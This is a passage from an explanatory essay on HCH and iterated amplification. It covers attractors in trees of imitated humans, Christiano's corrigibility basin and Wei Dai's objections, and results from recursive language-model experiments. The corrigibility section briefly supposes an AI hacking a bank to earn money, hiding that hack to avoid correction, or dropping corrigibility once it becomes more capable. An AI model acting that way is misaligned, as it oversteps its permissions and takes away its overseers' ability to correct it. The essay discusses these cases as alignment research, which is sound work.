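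In Steiner's example, "very sad text" is an attractor if a person who reads something very sad reliably writes something very sad. The wording and even the subject can change at every level while the sadness persists. The empty message is a single-message attractor if the person does nothing when given nothing. Attractors can also be good, since well-reasoned answers might lead readers to write well-reasoned answers.

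Steiner opens with a scene from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry tries to factor 181,429 with a time machine. Harry receives a note from his future self and then has to write the note he will send back. If the note he receives contains two numbers whose product is 181,429, he will copy them, and otherwise he will write down the next pair to try. Under this plan, only 397 and 457 make the two notes agree, so he expects to read those. His plan covers only blank notes and pairs of numbers, but the note reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". Harry is so shaken that he copies it out and gives up.

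In Steiner's version of HCH, which runs on a large but finite computer, a perfectly simulated person has two weeks to answer a question and can ask further simulations subquestions. Steiner asks whether this tree would give good answers if the only safety measure were some verbal advice on how to split up tasks. Because the simulation is perfect, any attractors come from HCH itself, so more accurate imitation wouldn't remove them.

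### Questions going down and answers coming up

Mathematicians usually study attractors by applying one function repeatedly, with each output as the only input to the next step. HCH doesn't quite fit this model, because questions pass down the tree and answers pass back up. A person's second question may depend on the answer to the first, which depends on everything in the subtree that produced it.

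One part of the tree does fit. Before any replies arrive, a person knows only the question they received, so their first subquestion is a function f of that question. The copy who receives it chooses a first subquestion in the same way, which gives the sequence

q, f(q), f(f(q)), …

This sequence has to end with someone who asks nothing, or the tree would never finish. Steiner gives the example of a person who asks about anti-malarial drugs when given a question about malaria vaccines, and about vaccines when given a question about drugs. HCH's designers would have to prevent such loops anyway, but a tree that finishes can still contain other attractors. For example, people at 15 successive levels could each work on a sad question and pass another one down before someone stops asking.

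The top asker reads only the answers that come back up, but attractors among answers are harder to define because a person's answer depends on their own question as well as on the replies they get. Someone who needs the date of a treaty will usually return a date, however sad the replies are. Steiner thinks there is almost certainly no small set of answers for which replies from the set always lead to another answer in the set, whatever the question. He therefore defines a "probable attractor" as a set that the answers stay in with high probability, given how the questions and other circumstances vary.

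If a probable attractor has a 10 percent chance of disappearing at each level, it lasts ten levels on average, and with a 1 percent chance it lasts 100. It can last forever if the chance falls quickly enough on the way up. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has at least an even chance of surviving however deep the tree is. If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is certain to disappear eventually and has only about a 5 percent chance of lasting 20 levels.

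Steiner isn't sure how common probable attractors are. They seem common if we start with a function that has attractors and add small random disturbances, but rare if we imagine something repeatedly pushing a machine into the worst nearby state.

### Why attractors look like ordinary behavior

Since people reword what they read, a lasting pattern has to recover from small changes. If one cheerful sentence gets into a sad text, the next reader probably still finds the text sad and may leave that sentence out. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on can't recover from errors this way. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that breaks the effect, the pattern has a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 levels. Steiner calls it a terrible attractor for this reason. He expects the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary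 human nature.

He has several guesses about what the attractor states might be. One way of framing a problem could reinforce itself, even if the person would have been just as happy with another. A convincing argument for working on something else could spread because it seems important, and so could an apparent solution to the whole problem. Tone might spread too, as in the sad text. Someone who has promised to stick to the task might still include a joke that is too funny to leave out, or a seductive conspiracy theory.

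Most of these attractors are not bad in themselves, but Steiner expects them to make answers worse because they persist due to human psychology rather than the quality of the reasoning. He also sees no reason to expect a single "good reasoning" attractor that works for every question. Good answers to different questions have little in common, whereas the same bad habit can appear under any question.

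Attractors are a different danger from the adversarial questions that worried David Udell. In a comment to him, Steiner argued that adversarial inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. Ordinary human habits lead people into attractors without any adversary, but a change in the system is more likely to eliminate attractors than adversarial inputs. Udell agreed, and said he had mainly been thinking of flashing lights and their equivalents in text.

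This partly helps experimenters, who can start with familiar habits instead of imagining inputs nobody has ever seen. But if a small change can remove an attractor, another can presumably create one, so a test of one person with one set of instructions may reveal little about the same person with slightly different instructions.

### Slow attractors

According to Steiner, how much attractors matter for HCH depends on how deep the tree is compared with how quickly the answers converge. It also depends on the size of the attractors. If there were millions of tiny ones, knowing that every answer ends up in one would hardly help predict the answers. A few large ones would make answers to very different questions resemble each other.

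A slow attractor is hard to detect in a small test. The following model, again with invented numbers, follows a single line of answers up the tree. At each level, an ordinary answer gives rise to a sad one with probability e, and a sad answer gives rise to an ordinary one with probability l. If the answer at the bottom is ordinary, the probability that the answer d levels up is sad is

e/(e + l) × (1 − (1 − e − l)^d)

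| Attractor | e | l | Depth 2 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow | 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 9% | 17% | 43% |
| Weak | 1% | 20% | 1.8% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A test at depth 2 would easily reveal the fast attractor. Telling the slow attractor from the weak one at that depth would take roughly 80,000 trees of each kind, even though the slow one eventually affects half of all answers and the weak one only a twentieth.

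A weak attractor and a slow one differ only in how hard the pattern is to escape, and small tests that begin with ordinary answers contain very few escapes. An experimenter can produce more by giving 50 people very sad sub-answers. About ten of them would write an ordinary answer if the attractor is weak, but probably one at most if it is slow. This test needs a few dozen readers instead of 80,000 trees, but it only works for patterns that someone has thought of, as does measuring a pass-on rate. People in a real tree also read several sub-answers at once, so the test would have to vary how many of them are sad.

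Iterated amplification might reach an attractor sooner than the tree it imitates. Steiner points out that a trained model will probably copy people partly by reasoning about what they would do, and can pick up their convergent behavior that way. A habit that takes 50 levels to develop in HCH might then appear after a few rounds of training. Training might also reward the model for answers that make people easier to predict, which would push them away from how they normally behave. Steiner thinks avoiding this might require expensive training data from a large share of real people.

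### Whether human research has the same problem

One commenter replied that if a reliable imitation of us is bound to end up in a strange attractor, so is our own research. If people can plausibly solve the alignment problem, imitations of them with more time should solve it too.

Steiner accepted that a person's ordinary life can be seen as a process with probable attractors, since each day's thinking starts from the day before. But he saw three differences between such a life and HCH. HCH consists of copies of one mind, which he called a psychological "monoculture". The messages between copies carry far less than a person's memory carries from one day to the next. And each copy is expected to return an answer, while a person can end the day with their thinking unfinished.

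The commenter thought the last difference depended only on how people use the tree. The top question could ask for the most useful thoughts about alignment after a million iterations. Each person would ask a copy for the results after one fewer iteration, study them, and spend the remaining time improving on them. This is Ought's relay with two weeks per turn instead of ten minutes. The commenter admitted that two weeks might be too short to learn the earlier results, and that reading them takes longer than remembering them, but thought longer turns would solve this.

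Human research is reassuring only if it has run long enough for its own attractors to appear. A million turns of two weeks is about 38,000 years, far longer than organized science has existed. So human research is also a fairly shallow experiment, though much deeper than any Ought ran.

The monoculture is the strongest of Steiner's three points. Suppose one researcher in five never picks up a mood from what they read. In a mixed group, a chain of sad answers reaches such a person after five levels on average, but in a tree made of copies of one of the other four, it never does. Steiner expects attractors in a monoculture to capture a wider range of starting points, last longer and be weirder. The commenter suggested imitating a whole group, perhaps everyone who works on the dangers of AI, communicating through a forum. This would restore some variety, but the tree would no longer consist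 of identical people.

Copies also share the person's initial frame of mind. If that person is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a philosophical question, every copy will be stuck too and will interpret the replies through that way of thinking. The person could ask the copies for arguments that might change their mind, but Steiner expects attractors to come back up the tree instead of the truth, and concludes that HCH depends heavily on "philosophical luck". Another commenter thought that people's ordinary limitations were probably a bigger problem for HCH than harmful messages, because those limitations already make people bad at running giant bureaucracies.

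A third commenter proposed a way to make the question exact. Let T be a table with an answer to every possible message. A person in a box is given each message in turn, with unlimited access to T, and their answers form a new table, F(T). If T contains what the person would answer alone, applying F once gives the answers of a tree of depth one, and applying it 20 times gives those of a tree of depth 20. If messages have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible tables, so the sequence of tables must eventually repeat.

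The argument proves that the answers can't keep changing in new ways forever, but the commenter conceded that convergence can be extremely slow. With messages of up to 10,000 characters, there are more than 10^21,000 possible messages, and the number of possible tables is that number raised to its own power. The argument guarantees only that the sequence repeats before it runs out of tables, which doesn't help predict how a tree of depth 20 behaves.

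The sequence settles much sooner if people split questions well. If every question breaks down within D levels into questions that people can answer without help, the table stops changing after D levels, and a deeper tree gives the same answers. If the questions lead back to themselves, as with vaccines and drugs, the answers could keep alternating between one at even depths and another at odd depths.

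Steiner replied that he cared less about exact repetition than about properties that pass from the replies a person reads into the answer they write. For example, every answer could be sad in a table that had stopped changing, or well reasoned in one that kept changing forever.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

Christiano had argued some years earlier, in *Corrigibility* (2017), that self-repair could work in favor of safety. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, understand what it is doing and stay in control. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists and may grow. If the agent is corrigible, it prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them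 better.

An agent that is close enough to corrigible should therefore become more corrigible over time. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He contrasts walking along a balance beam, where one could fall off at any moment, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path.

He considers this an important part of his optimism about amplification. As people and models combine into larger groups, the group's values may drift, but the group will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. The induction from one level to the next can then tolerate imperfect levels, as long as none makes a mistake big enough to leave the basin.

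A simple calculation shows what this claim means for depth. Suppose each level adds a new error of size 1 and multiplies the error it inherits by c:

| c | Total error at depth 2 | Depth 20 | Depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 57 | about 138,000 |

Christiano's argument implies that c is below 1 near corrigible behavior. If people are slowly sliding into one of Steiner's bad attractors, c may be slightly above 1 at first. The two predictions differ enormously at depth 100, but noisy measurements from a shallow test could easily be too imprecise to distinguish a c of 1 from a c of 1.1. Steiner and Christiano could also both be right, because a tree might reliably correct factual mistakes while its tone or framing of problems drifts.

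Christiano calls his account a simplification and "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes would move an agent out of the basin, and says designers have to make such changes unlikely. He later said he was less convinced that corrigibility is the right concept for behavior inside an amplified group, though he still thought it was a good way to reason about how the finished system treats its users.

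He also discusses Yudkowsky's worry that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weaker than people might behave in extreme ways once it reconsiders the principle of corrigibility with greater intelligence. Christiano rejects this because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons in the first place, rather than to be an explicit principle that it could reconsider. A weak system would look much the same in either case.

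### Wei Dai's doubts

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argues that people might lose their ability to be helpful when they split tasks into small pieces. Helping someone requires a sense of what they mean and what they would object to. People can't fully explain this sense, just as translators can't fully explain how they translate. Someone who sees only fragments of a task would take requests too literally. For example, a system asked to make money might hack into a bank, even though its user would consider this wrong.

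Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence and not nearly severe enough to push the system out of the basin. Corrigibility would fail if the system hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He hopes to start with a core of reasoning that never works against correction, and expects the system to understand users better as amplification continues. But his plan also requires the system to become competent enough to be in the basin. A shallow tree might not be that competent yet, so a clumsy result at depth 2 would be weak evidence against his view.

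Wei Dai objects to extrapolation because of how such a system learns what people value. At first it has to improvise, without the instincts that people inherit and develop over a lifetime. Later it has to work out a better method from first principles. Wei Dai sees these as independent risks, so a system that does well at the first could still fail at the second. It might make its method worse, improve it too slowly or settle on the wrong one without noticing.

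Christiano saw no particular qualitative change between the short run and the long run. He thought that if the short-term behavior works out, the long-term behavior isn't that concerning, because a system has to be fairly sophisticated to behave reasonably, and in particular to avoid catastrophic overconfidence, even in the short term. But he agreed that whether deliberation itself makes values drift would remain an open question even with the core he hopes for.

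Wei Dai asked whether anything short of building the system could answer the question. He expected clear results to require a lot of amplification, probably too much for a project like Ought. Earlier in the discussion, William Saunders had been more hopeful and suggested testing this in Ought's experiments. Wei Dai also wanted empirical work, and sent the discussion to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. Ought's later film-review experiments didn't test whether a group corrects its own drift.

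In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai raised the problem that the overseer's preferences may be distorted even if corrigibility works perfectly. People may, for instance, give too much weight to a contemporary ideology or prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. A corrigible AI would help such a person get what they want. The outcome can be good only if there is a second basin of attraction, around the values the overseer would hold if they weren't mistaken. Wei Dai asks how anyone could find out whether this basin exists.

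One commenter guessed that it does, but that it is wide in some directions and very thin in others, so people would have to be careful in the right ways. This is harder to test than whether sadness spreads, because experimenters can recognize sad text but can't measure how far a person's values are from the correct ones without already knowing the correct ones. HCH makes the problem worse because every node shares the overseer's distortion and none has a reason to object to it.

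*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a broader case against relying on gradual correction. The essay compares developing an AI to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, though the builder can test it only on a lake. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor steering. After the builder fixes these, further tests reveal no problems, but the ship may still break up in a storm. A corrigible AI helps with the repairs, but it has to guess at the storm's effects just as its designers do.

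The essay concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail, based on a rough count of flaws that every available test could miss. It also notes that people who set out to list flaws may overestimate the risk. Some of its examples fit HCH poorly because each node in HCH starts afresh. One such example is an AI that changes its goals after years of learning and redesigning itself. These examples fit iterated amplification better, because each round trains a new model.

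Shipbuilders make ships that survive storms by estimating the greatest force the waves could exert and testing each part separately against it. The equivalent for HCH would be to give one person far sadder, funnier or more persuasive sub-answers than any small tree produces, and see whether their own answers move back towards normal. Engineers can calculate wave forces from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how persuasive or strange an answer could become after 20 levels.

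## Language models that call themselves

Researchers can use language models to build a tree of identical nodes and choose its depth, at a small fraction of the cost of hiring people. Most tests on realistic tasks have still stopped at depths of one to three, but researchers have gone past 20 levels with small models that evaluate arithmetic expressions.

### Nested arithmetic and book summaries

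The toy problems that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used in 2018 already needed several levels. A node that has to apply a permutation 64 times can ask about 32 applications, the next node can ask about 16, and so on for six levels. A hand-written program supplied these splits. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, later tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could produce the steps itself when given ten worked examples.

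GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. It rewrote the expression after each operation, first as (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then as (2 + 32) × 9, until it reached 306. All the steps were in one text, so they formed a chain without separate nodes. For comparison, GPT-3 also answered similar problems without writing any steps.

EleutherAI doesn't state how many operations each depth involves, but it compares depth 1 to a task with two operations. If each further level adds two more, every operation is equally hard, and errors are independent, then depth-1 accuracy predicts accuracy on deeper problems. Accuracy at depth 2 should be 0.66², or 44 percent.

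| Depth | Operations | Direct answer | With steps | Predicted from depth 1 | Malformed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15% | 66% | | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 39% | 44% | 26% |
| 3 | 6 | 2% | 17% | 29% | 46% |

The prediction is roughly right at depth 2 and much too high at depth 3. If each level adds only one operation, the predictions rise to 54 and 44 percent, and the results fall further short of them.

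The malformed responses probably explain the difference. They had the wrong number of steps or contained something unreadable, usually because of unbalanced brackets. If they all led to wrong answers, GPT-3's accuracy on the remaining problems was 69, 53 and 32 percent. From the first figure we would predict 48 and 34 percent for the other two, which is close to what happened. So the arithmetic became less reliable at about the expected rate, but malformed responses rose from 5 to 46 percent, and the depth 1 results alone would have given little reason to expect that.

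EleutherAI also built a real tree. It defined a function f, a function g that uses f twice, and a function h that uses g twice. GPT-3 listed the function values it needed, answered each of these subquestions, and combined the answers. Its accuracy was 22 percent at depth 1, 5.7 percent at depth 2 and 0.9 percent at depth 3. When it answered directly, its accuracy was 2.8, 0.6 and 0 percent.

EleutherAI notes that accuracy fell much faster here than in the chain. But the number of evaluations also grew faster. If depth 1 means evaluating f alone, the three depths take one, three and seven evaluations. If errors were independent, 22 percent accuracy at depth 1 would imply 1.1 percent at depth 2 and 0.0025 percent at depth 3. GPT-3's actual accuracy at depth 3 was several hundred times higher. Errors were probably far from independent, because a problem with small numbers is easy in all its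 parts. One of EleutherAI's printed examples even defines h so that it needs the same value of g twice.

The same kind of extrapolation was therefore too optimistic for the chain and much too pessimistic for the tree. The absolute figures for the tree are also hard to interpret, because GPT-3 was supposed to learn the procedure from EleutherAI's instructions, and the printed example of them contains mistakes. One line reads 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 = 35 + 38 = 76, where the final answer is right but both products are wrong.

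EleutherAI found that splitting word problems from the MathQA dataset into steps didn't help GPT-3. It scored between 21 and 22 percent, while guessing would give 20. The steps often need a fact, such as distance = speed × time, that the worked solutions don't state.

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a tree for a task without exact answers in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarized passages of a book, then summarized groups of these summaries, until one was left. Around 5 percent of the time, people who had read the book rated the result 6 out of 7, about as good as an average human summary. Such a tree can be shallow, since three levels turn 100,000 words into 100 if each shortens the text tenfold. But a node near the top receives only summaries, so it can't recover a clue that a lower node left out, even one needed to understand the ending.

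### Reading a long text through code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses self-calls to handle texts that are too long for a model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. The long text is stored as a variable in a programming environment, and the model is told only its length and what kind of text it is. The model writes code to print a few lines, search for keywords or cut the text into pieces, and the code can send any piece to another model along with a question. The answers are stored as variables, which the model can count, combine or return.

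One of the tasks, OOLONG, shows why this is useful. The text might contain a thousand trivia questions, and the model has to count how many ask for an abbreviation or for an entity, such as a language of the Sioux. Keyword searches don't help much, because the model has to judge what each question is asking for. It can write a loop that sends each question to a helper for a label and then counts the labels.

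In the original experiments the depth was one, so the helpers were ordinary models that couldn't call anyone else. When GPT-5 was at the top, the helpers were copies of the smaller GPT-5-mini, to save money. The other model was Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues also ran both models with the programming environment but no helpers. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5, code only | GPT-5, code and helpers | Qwen3-Coder alone | Qwen3-Coder, code only | Qwen3-Coder, code and helpers |
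|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24 | 58 | 62 | 20 | 66 | 56 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 0 | 46 | 45 |
| OOLONG | 44 | 36 | 57 | 36 | 44 | 48 |
| OOLONG with pairs of entries | 0 | 44 | 58 | 0 | 17 | 23 |

Both models scored zero on the research questions when working alone because the documents didn't fit in their contexts. Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from the programming environment. Asking helpers added three or four points for GPT-5 and made Qwen3-Coder slightly or considerably worse, depending on the task. On the OOLONG tasks, where nearly every line matters, helpers improved both models' scores. OOLONG had only 50 questions, and the version with pairs had only 20.

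The models didn't always use calls sensibly. When its instructions didn't warn against it, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks. In one OOLONG run, it reproduced its correct answer more than five times and then submitted a wrong one. In the inductive argument for HCH, this corresponds to the last step failing even though the node had everything it needed.

A 2026 revision of *Recursive Language Models* reports results for recursion depths of up to three. GPT-5 mostly improved as depth increased, while Qwen3-Coder did worse at depth three than at depth one on three of the four tasks. Whether more depth helps therefore depends on the model, even with the same tasks and environment.

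A tree of depth one also has no nodes that receive a fragment of a task and have to split it further without having seen the original. Zhang and colleagues used recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder to train a small model, with eight billion parameters, to act as the top node. They didn't train the helpers, because these receive ordinary requests that any language model can answer. That is reasonable at depth one, where each node either splits a task or answers a question. Nodes that have to split a fragment first appear at depth two, and in a tree of depth 20, every node that asks questions is of this kind except the one at the top. An experiment at depth one can't test how well these nodes do.

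### Scores at depths zero, one and two

Daren Wang (2026) tested the next level in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a small reproduction published in March that used two open Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. At depth zero the model read the text directly. At depth one it had the programming environment and ordinary helpers, and at depth two the helpers had environments and helpers of their own.

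One task was OOLONG, with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, or word pieces. The other was simple retrieval, in which the model has to find a "magic number" hidden in unrelated text. Each score comes from one run on 20 questions:

| Task | Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Simple retrieval | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
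| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42% | 34% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 87% | 60% | 55% |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but the evidence for a decline from depth one to depth two is weak. DeepSeek found 17 of the 20 numbers at depth one and 14 at depth two. If the two depths were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45 percent of the time. Chance would produce a drop as large as the one from 20 at depth zero to 14 at depth two only about 2 percent of the time. But between those depths the model also switches from reading the text to searching it with code, a change unrelated to depth. Kimi's decline on OOLONG between depths one and two amounts to a single question.

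DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is misleading too. It had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so the apparent jump to 42 percent at depth one is weak evidence of better reasoning.

DeepSeek took longer at greater depths, averaging 3.6 seconds per retrieval question at depth zero, 89 seconds at depth one and 345 seconds at depth two. The number of tokens fell from about 25,000 at depth one to 20,000 at depth two. Wang attributes this partly to runs that broke down early and partly to slow loops in which the model checked answers it already had.

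Wang's records show that the runs failed in several ways. Kimi sometimes returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek once spent 12 minutes writing out every step of a count and never gave the result in the required form. A third failure looks more like the drift that HCH's critics expect. When asked for the magic numbers in the text, DeepSeek returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which in physics are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. Wang says the recursion made the model lose its connection to the text. A helper that saw the question without the relevant passage could reasonably give this answer.

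Three data points are also too few to extrapolate from. If each level multiplied DeepSeek's retrieval score by 0.85, the score would be 72 percent at depth two, close to the measured 70, and 4 percent at depth 20. Kimi scored 90 percent at depths one and two, and if its score stayed the same, it would still be 90 percent at depth 20.

A single recursive configuration can also make a strong model much less accurate. *DAR* (2026) compares several ways of answering questions about how rules apply, including a recursive set-up that allowed ten rounds and 50 calls to helpers. The strongest models lost the most accuracy in this set-up. GPT-5.1 answered 86 percent of the questions in a set called Airline correctly when it worked directly, but only 13 percent in the recursive set-up. Its accuracy fell from 69 to 11 percent on a set with numerical answers, but only from 70 to 68 percent on yes-or-no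 questions, where Qwen3-Coder improved from 59 to 70 percent.

Many of the failures concern how to operate the environment, which a person at an HCH node wouldn't have to learn from a page of instructions, so these results shouldn't be read as measurements of HCH at shallow depth. Training can fix some of these failures. Qwen3-Coder misused the command for submitting an answer in 16 percent of the turns that Zhang and colleagues collected for training. They used a program to correct such mistakes, and the small model they trained on the corrected runs did much better. The large models in these experiments all date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

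### What unlimited depth adds

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that depth can change which problems a system can solve. Their model has one command that opens a fresh context for a subquestion, and another that closes that context, discards its reasoning and returns only the answer to the context that opened it. Each context can hold about S tokens, which must be enough to include the original problem. Contexts waiting for an answer are kept in storage and don't count towards S.

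With these rules, the power of the system depends on how deeply the calls may be nested. The last column gives the result when S grows as some fixed power of the length of the problem:

| Method | What a context of size S allows | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| One context, no calls | Computations of about S steps, and no more than about S² | P (polynomial time) |
| One context with repeated summaries | Any computation that needs about S units of memory | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
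| Calls nested to a fixed depth | The same as repeated summaries | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to any depth | Computations of up to about 2^S steps | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

Calls to a fixed depth are no better than summaries. If the depth is three, at most four contexts are open at any moment, from the top node to the one currently working, and together they contain at most 4S tokens. One model with a context four times as large could keep all of this as notes, update them as it worked, and carry out the same computation. A depth of 50 would need a context 51 times as large, but for any depth fixed in advance, the multiple stays the same however long the problem is. Yang and colleagues also prove that no other way of managing a single context does better than summaries.

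If the depth can grow with the problem, the waiting contexts can contain far more than any set of notes. For example, a tree can use them to simulate a simple computer with a long tape. At each step the computer reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighboring cell. A cell's content after step t depends only on that cell and its two neighbors after step t − 1, provided that each cell's record includes whether the computer is there and what it is about to do. To find a cell's content after step t, a node can therefore ask three copies about step t − 1, and so on back to the starting tape, which every node can read.

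Each of these questions contains two numbers, a step and a cell. For a computation of a trillion steps, neither number has more than 13 digits, although the tape might be far too long for any node to write down. So people with small notebooks could carry out a very large computation if the tree is deep enough. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had reached the same conclusion about HCH in his post *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Even if nodes can only exchange one short question for one short answer, a tree can solve any problem computable in exponential time.

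This method needs one level of the tree for each step of the computer, so a tree of depth 20 covers only 20 steps, even though it has 5.2 billion nodes. Only 441 of the questions at those nodes are distinct, because the same cells come up repeatedly. A shared list of answers would save nearly all the work, but neither the basic model of Yang and colleagues nor HCH has one.

A tree with 20 levels can also cover far more steps, about a million, if each level halves the distance. To do this, a node asks one copy for the computer's complete state at the halfway point, then asks a second copy to continue from there. But every question must then contain the complete state, so the notes must be as large as the computer's memory. The exponential gain requires questions that stay short while the tree's depth grows enormously.

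### Whether a shallow tree is a small version of a deep one

Taken at face value, the result supports HCH's critics. If the hope is that a very deep tree could solve problems that no careful note-taker could, a test at depth two or three can't show whether it would. By summarizing, a single model with a context a few times larger could achieve everything that a fixed-depth tree does, so good results in such a test could come from summarizing alone.

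Checking the deep tree's answers also gets harder. PSPACE and EXPTIME are widely believed to be different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, an extremely deep tree could compute some answers that no shallow tree could compute independently for comparison. The overseer would have to rely on whatever evidence the deep tree provides.

In Yang and colleagues' terms, a tree is deep only if its depth keeps growing with the size of the problem. Depths of 3, 20 and a million are all fixed, so the result gives no reason to expect an abrupt change between the trees researchers have run and a tree with 20 levels. The result matters for the ideal version of HCH, in which people can consult copies without limit, and for anyone who uses the power of that ideal as a reason to build a finite approximation.

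The proofs also assume perfectly reliable nodes. In the tape example, a wrong answer about one cell can easily make the node above it wrong too, and at one mistake per million answers, the 20-level tree would contain about 5,200 mistakes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes may build up with depth. They reply that a single long chain of reasoning has the same problem, and that a recursive model at least discards a subtask's faulty reasoning before it can confuse other parts of the work. That helps, but the subtask's wrong answer still gets passed on.

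The first of two exact tasks required a trained three-billion-parameter model to say whether a logic puzzle has a solution. The model learned to guess that one statement is true, hand the simplified puzzle to a copy of itself, and try the opposite guess if the copy found a contradiction. Training puzzles had at most 15 variables, so the trees were at most about 15 levels deep. The model was right on 98 of 100 easy puzzles, 95 of 100 medium ones and 64 of 100 hard ones, where a coin toss would get 50. It had trained only on easy and medium puzzles, so some of what it learned carried over to the hard ones, though much less than one would expect from the first two scores.

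These nodes had an advantage over the workers in factored cognition. Each node received the original puzzle along with its own part, so it always had the overall goal.

The second task was to decide which player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. A program worked out the full proof for each position, and a model with about three million parameters learned to reproduce it. In the recursive version, each node handled one position and called copies of the model on the positions that could follow. Yang and colleagues compared this version with one that wrote the whole proof in a single text and another that erased intermediate work as it went.

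When the test positions needed proofs of the same length as in training, the recursive model reproduced 92 percent of them exactly, compared with 73 percent for the model with one long text. When the models were trained on shorter proofs and tested on longer ones, the recursive model reproduced 39 percent and the other model 1 percent. Each node in the recursive model read at most 54 tokens, while the longest single text had 16,356.

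This experiment also shows that a right answer can be misleading. The model with one long text named the correct winner 97 percent of the time, but only 82 percent of its runs contained a valid proof of the right result. For the recursive model, the figures were 99 and 97 percent. An experimenter who looked only at the final answers would have thought the two models were about equally good, and would have been surprised by the difference between them on longer proofs.

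### Training on shallow trees and testing on deep ones

In September 2026, three of these researchers and David McAllester published *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far of whether behavior learned at shallow depth carries over to greater depth. They trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Some functions call others or themselves, so a short expression can require a long computation.

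Two models with the same design were trained on the same computations. One model's input included everything written so far, including the work on other subquestions. The other's input included only its current subquestion and the answers that had come back. For the depth test, both models trained only on computations with at most ten levels, and the deepest test problems had 22 levels or more.

The model that saw everything got steadily worse as the depth increased, while the recursive model remained accurate throughout. In a separate test, training was limited to computations of up to 595 tokens:

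| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Model that sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Up to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Within the training limit, both models were highly accurate, and a shallow experiment that measured only accuracy would have shown no difference between them. At one and a half times the limit, one model was still nearly perfect, while the other's accuracy was falling toward 10 percent, the rate expected from guessing a digit.

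The recursive model was also extremely reliable at each step. It was 98.6 percent accurate on computations between 2 and 2.5 times the limit, which contain roughly 1,300 tokens, so it made about one fatal error per 100,000 tokens. By comparison, a step in the argument for a true claim failed about 19 percent of the time in Ought's depth-2 claim trees.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between the models with a simple formula. Let x be the complete record of a computation, and let Π(x) be the part of it that the current node can see. A recursive model always has the form

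f(x) = g(Π(x))

where g is the rule that the node follows. If two computations look the same to the node, it does the same thing in both. So if a model without randomness handled a particular view correctly in training, it will handle that view correctly in a tree of any depth. It makes no difference how many levels are above the node or what the original question was.

This is an exact version of the inductive argument for HCH, and its guarantee likewise covers only views that occurred in training. The recursive model's accuracy fell in the longest computations because some nodes had more to read than any node in training, not because of depth itself.

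The arithmetic task makes this condition unusually easy to meet because every number is a single digit, so a sub-answer from a tree 22 levels deep looks just like one from a tree two levels deep. HCH sub-answers are written in ordinary language and vary far more, though the message limits that William Saunders studied would make HCH more like the arithmetic task.

The model with everything in its context failed because it could rely on coincidences. To show this, Yang and colleagues arranged the training problems so that the final answer always equaled a number returned by some call deep in the computation. The model could therefore get the right answer by doing the arithmetic or by copying that number. It scored 100 percent on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers removed the coincidence, its accuracy fell to 7 percent, and in 93 percent of cases it gave the number from the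 deep call. The recursive model didn't have that number in its context, and its accuracy fell only from 100 to 87 percent. Five other planted coincidences had similar effects.

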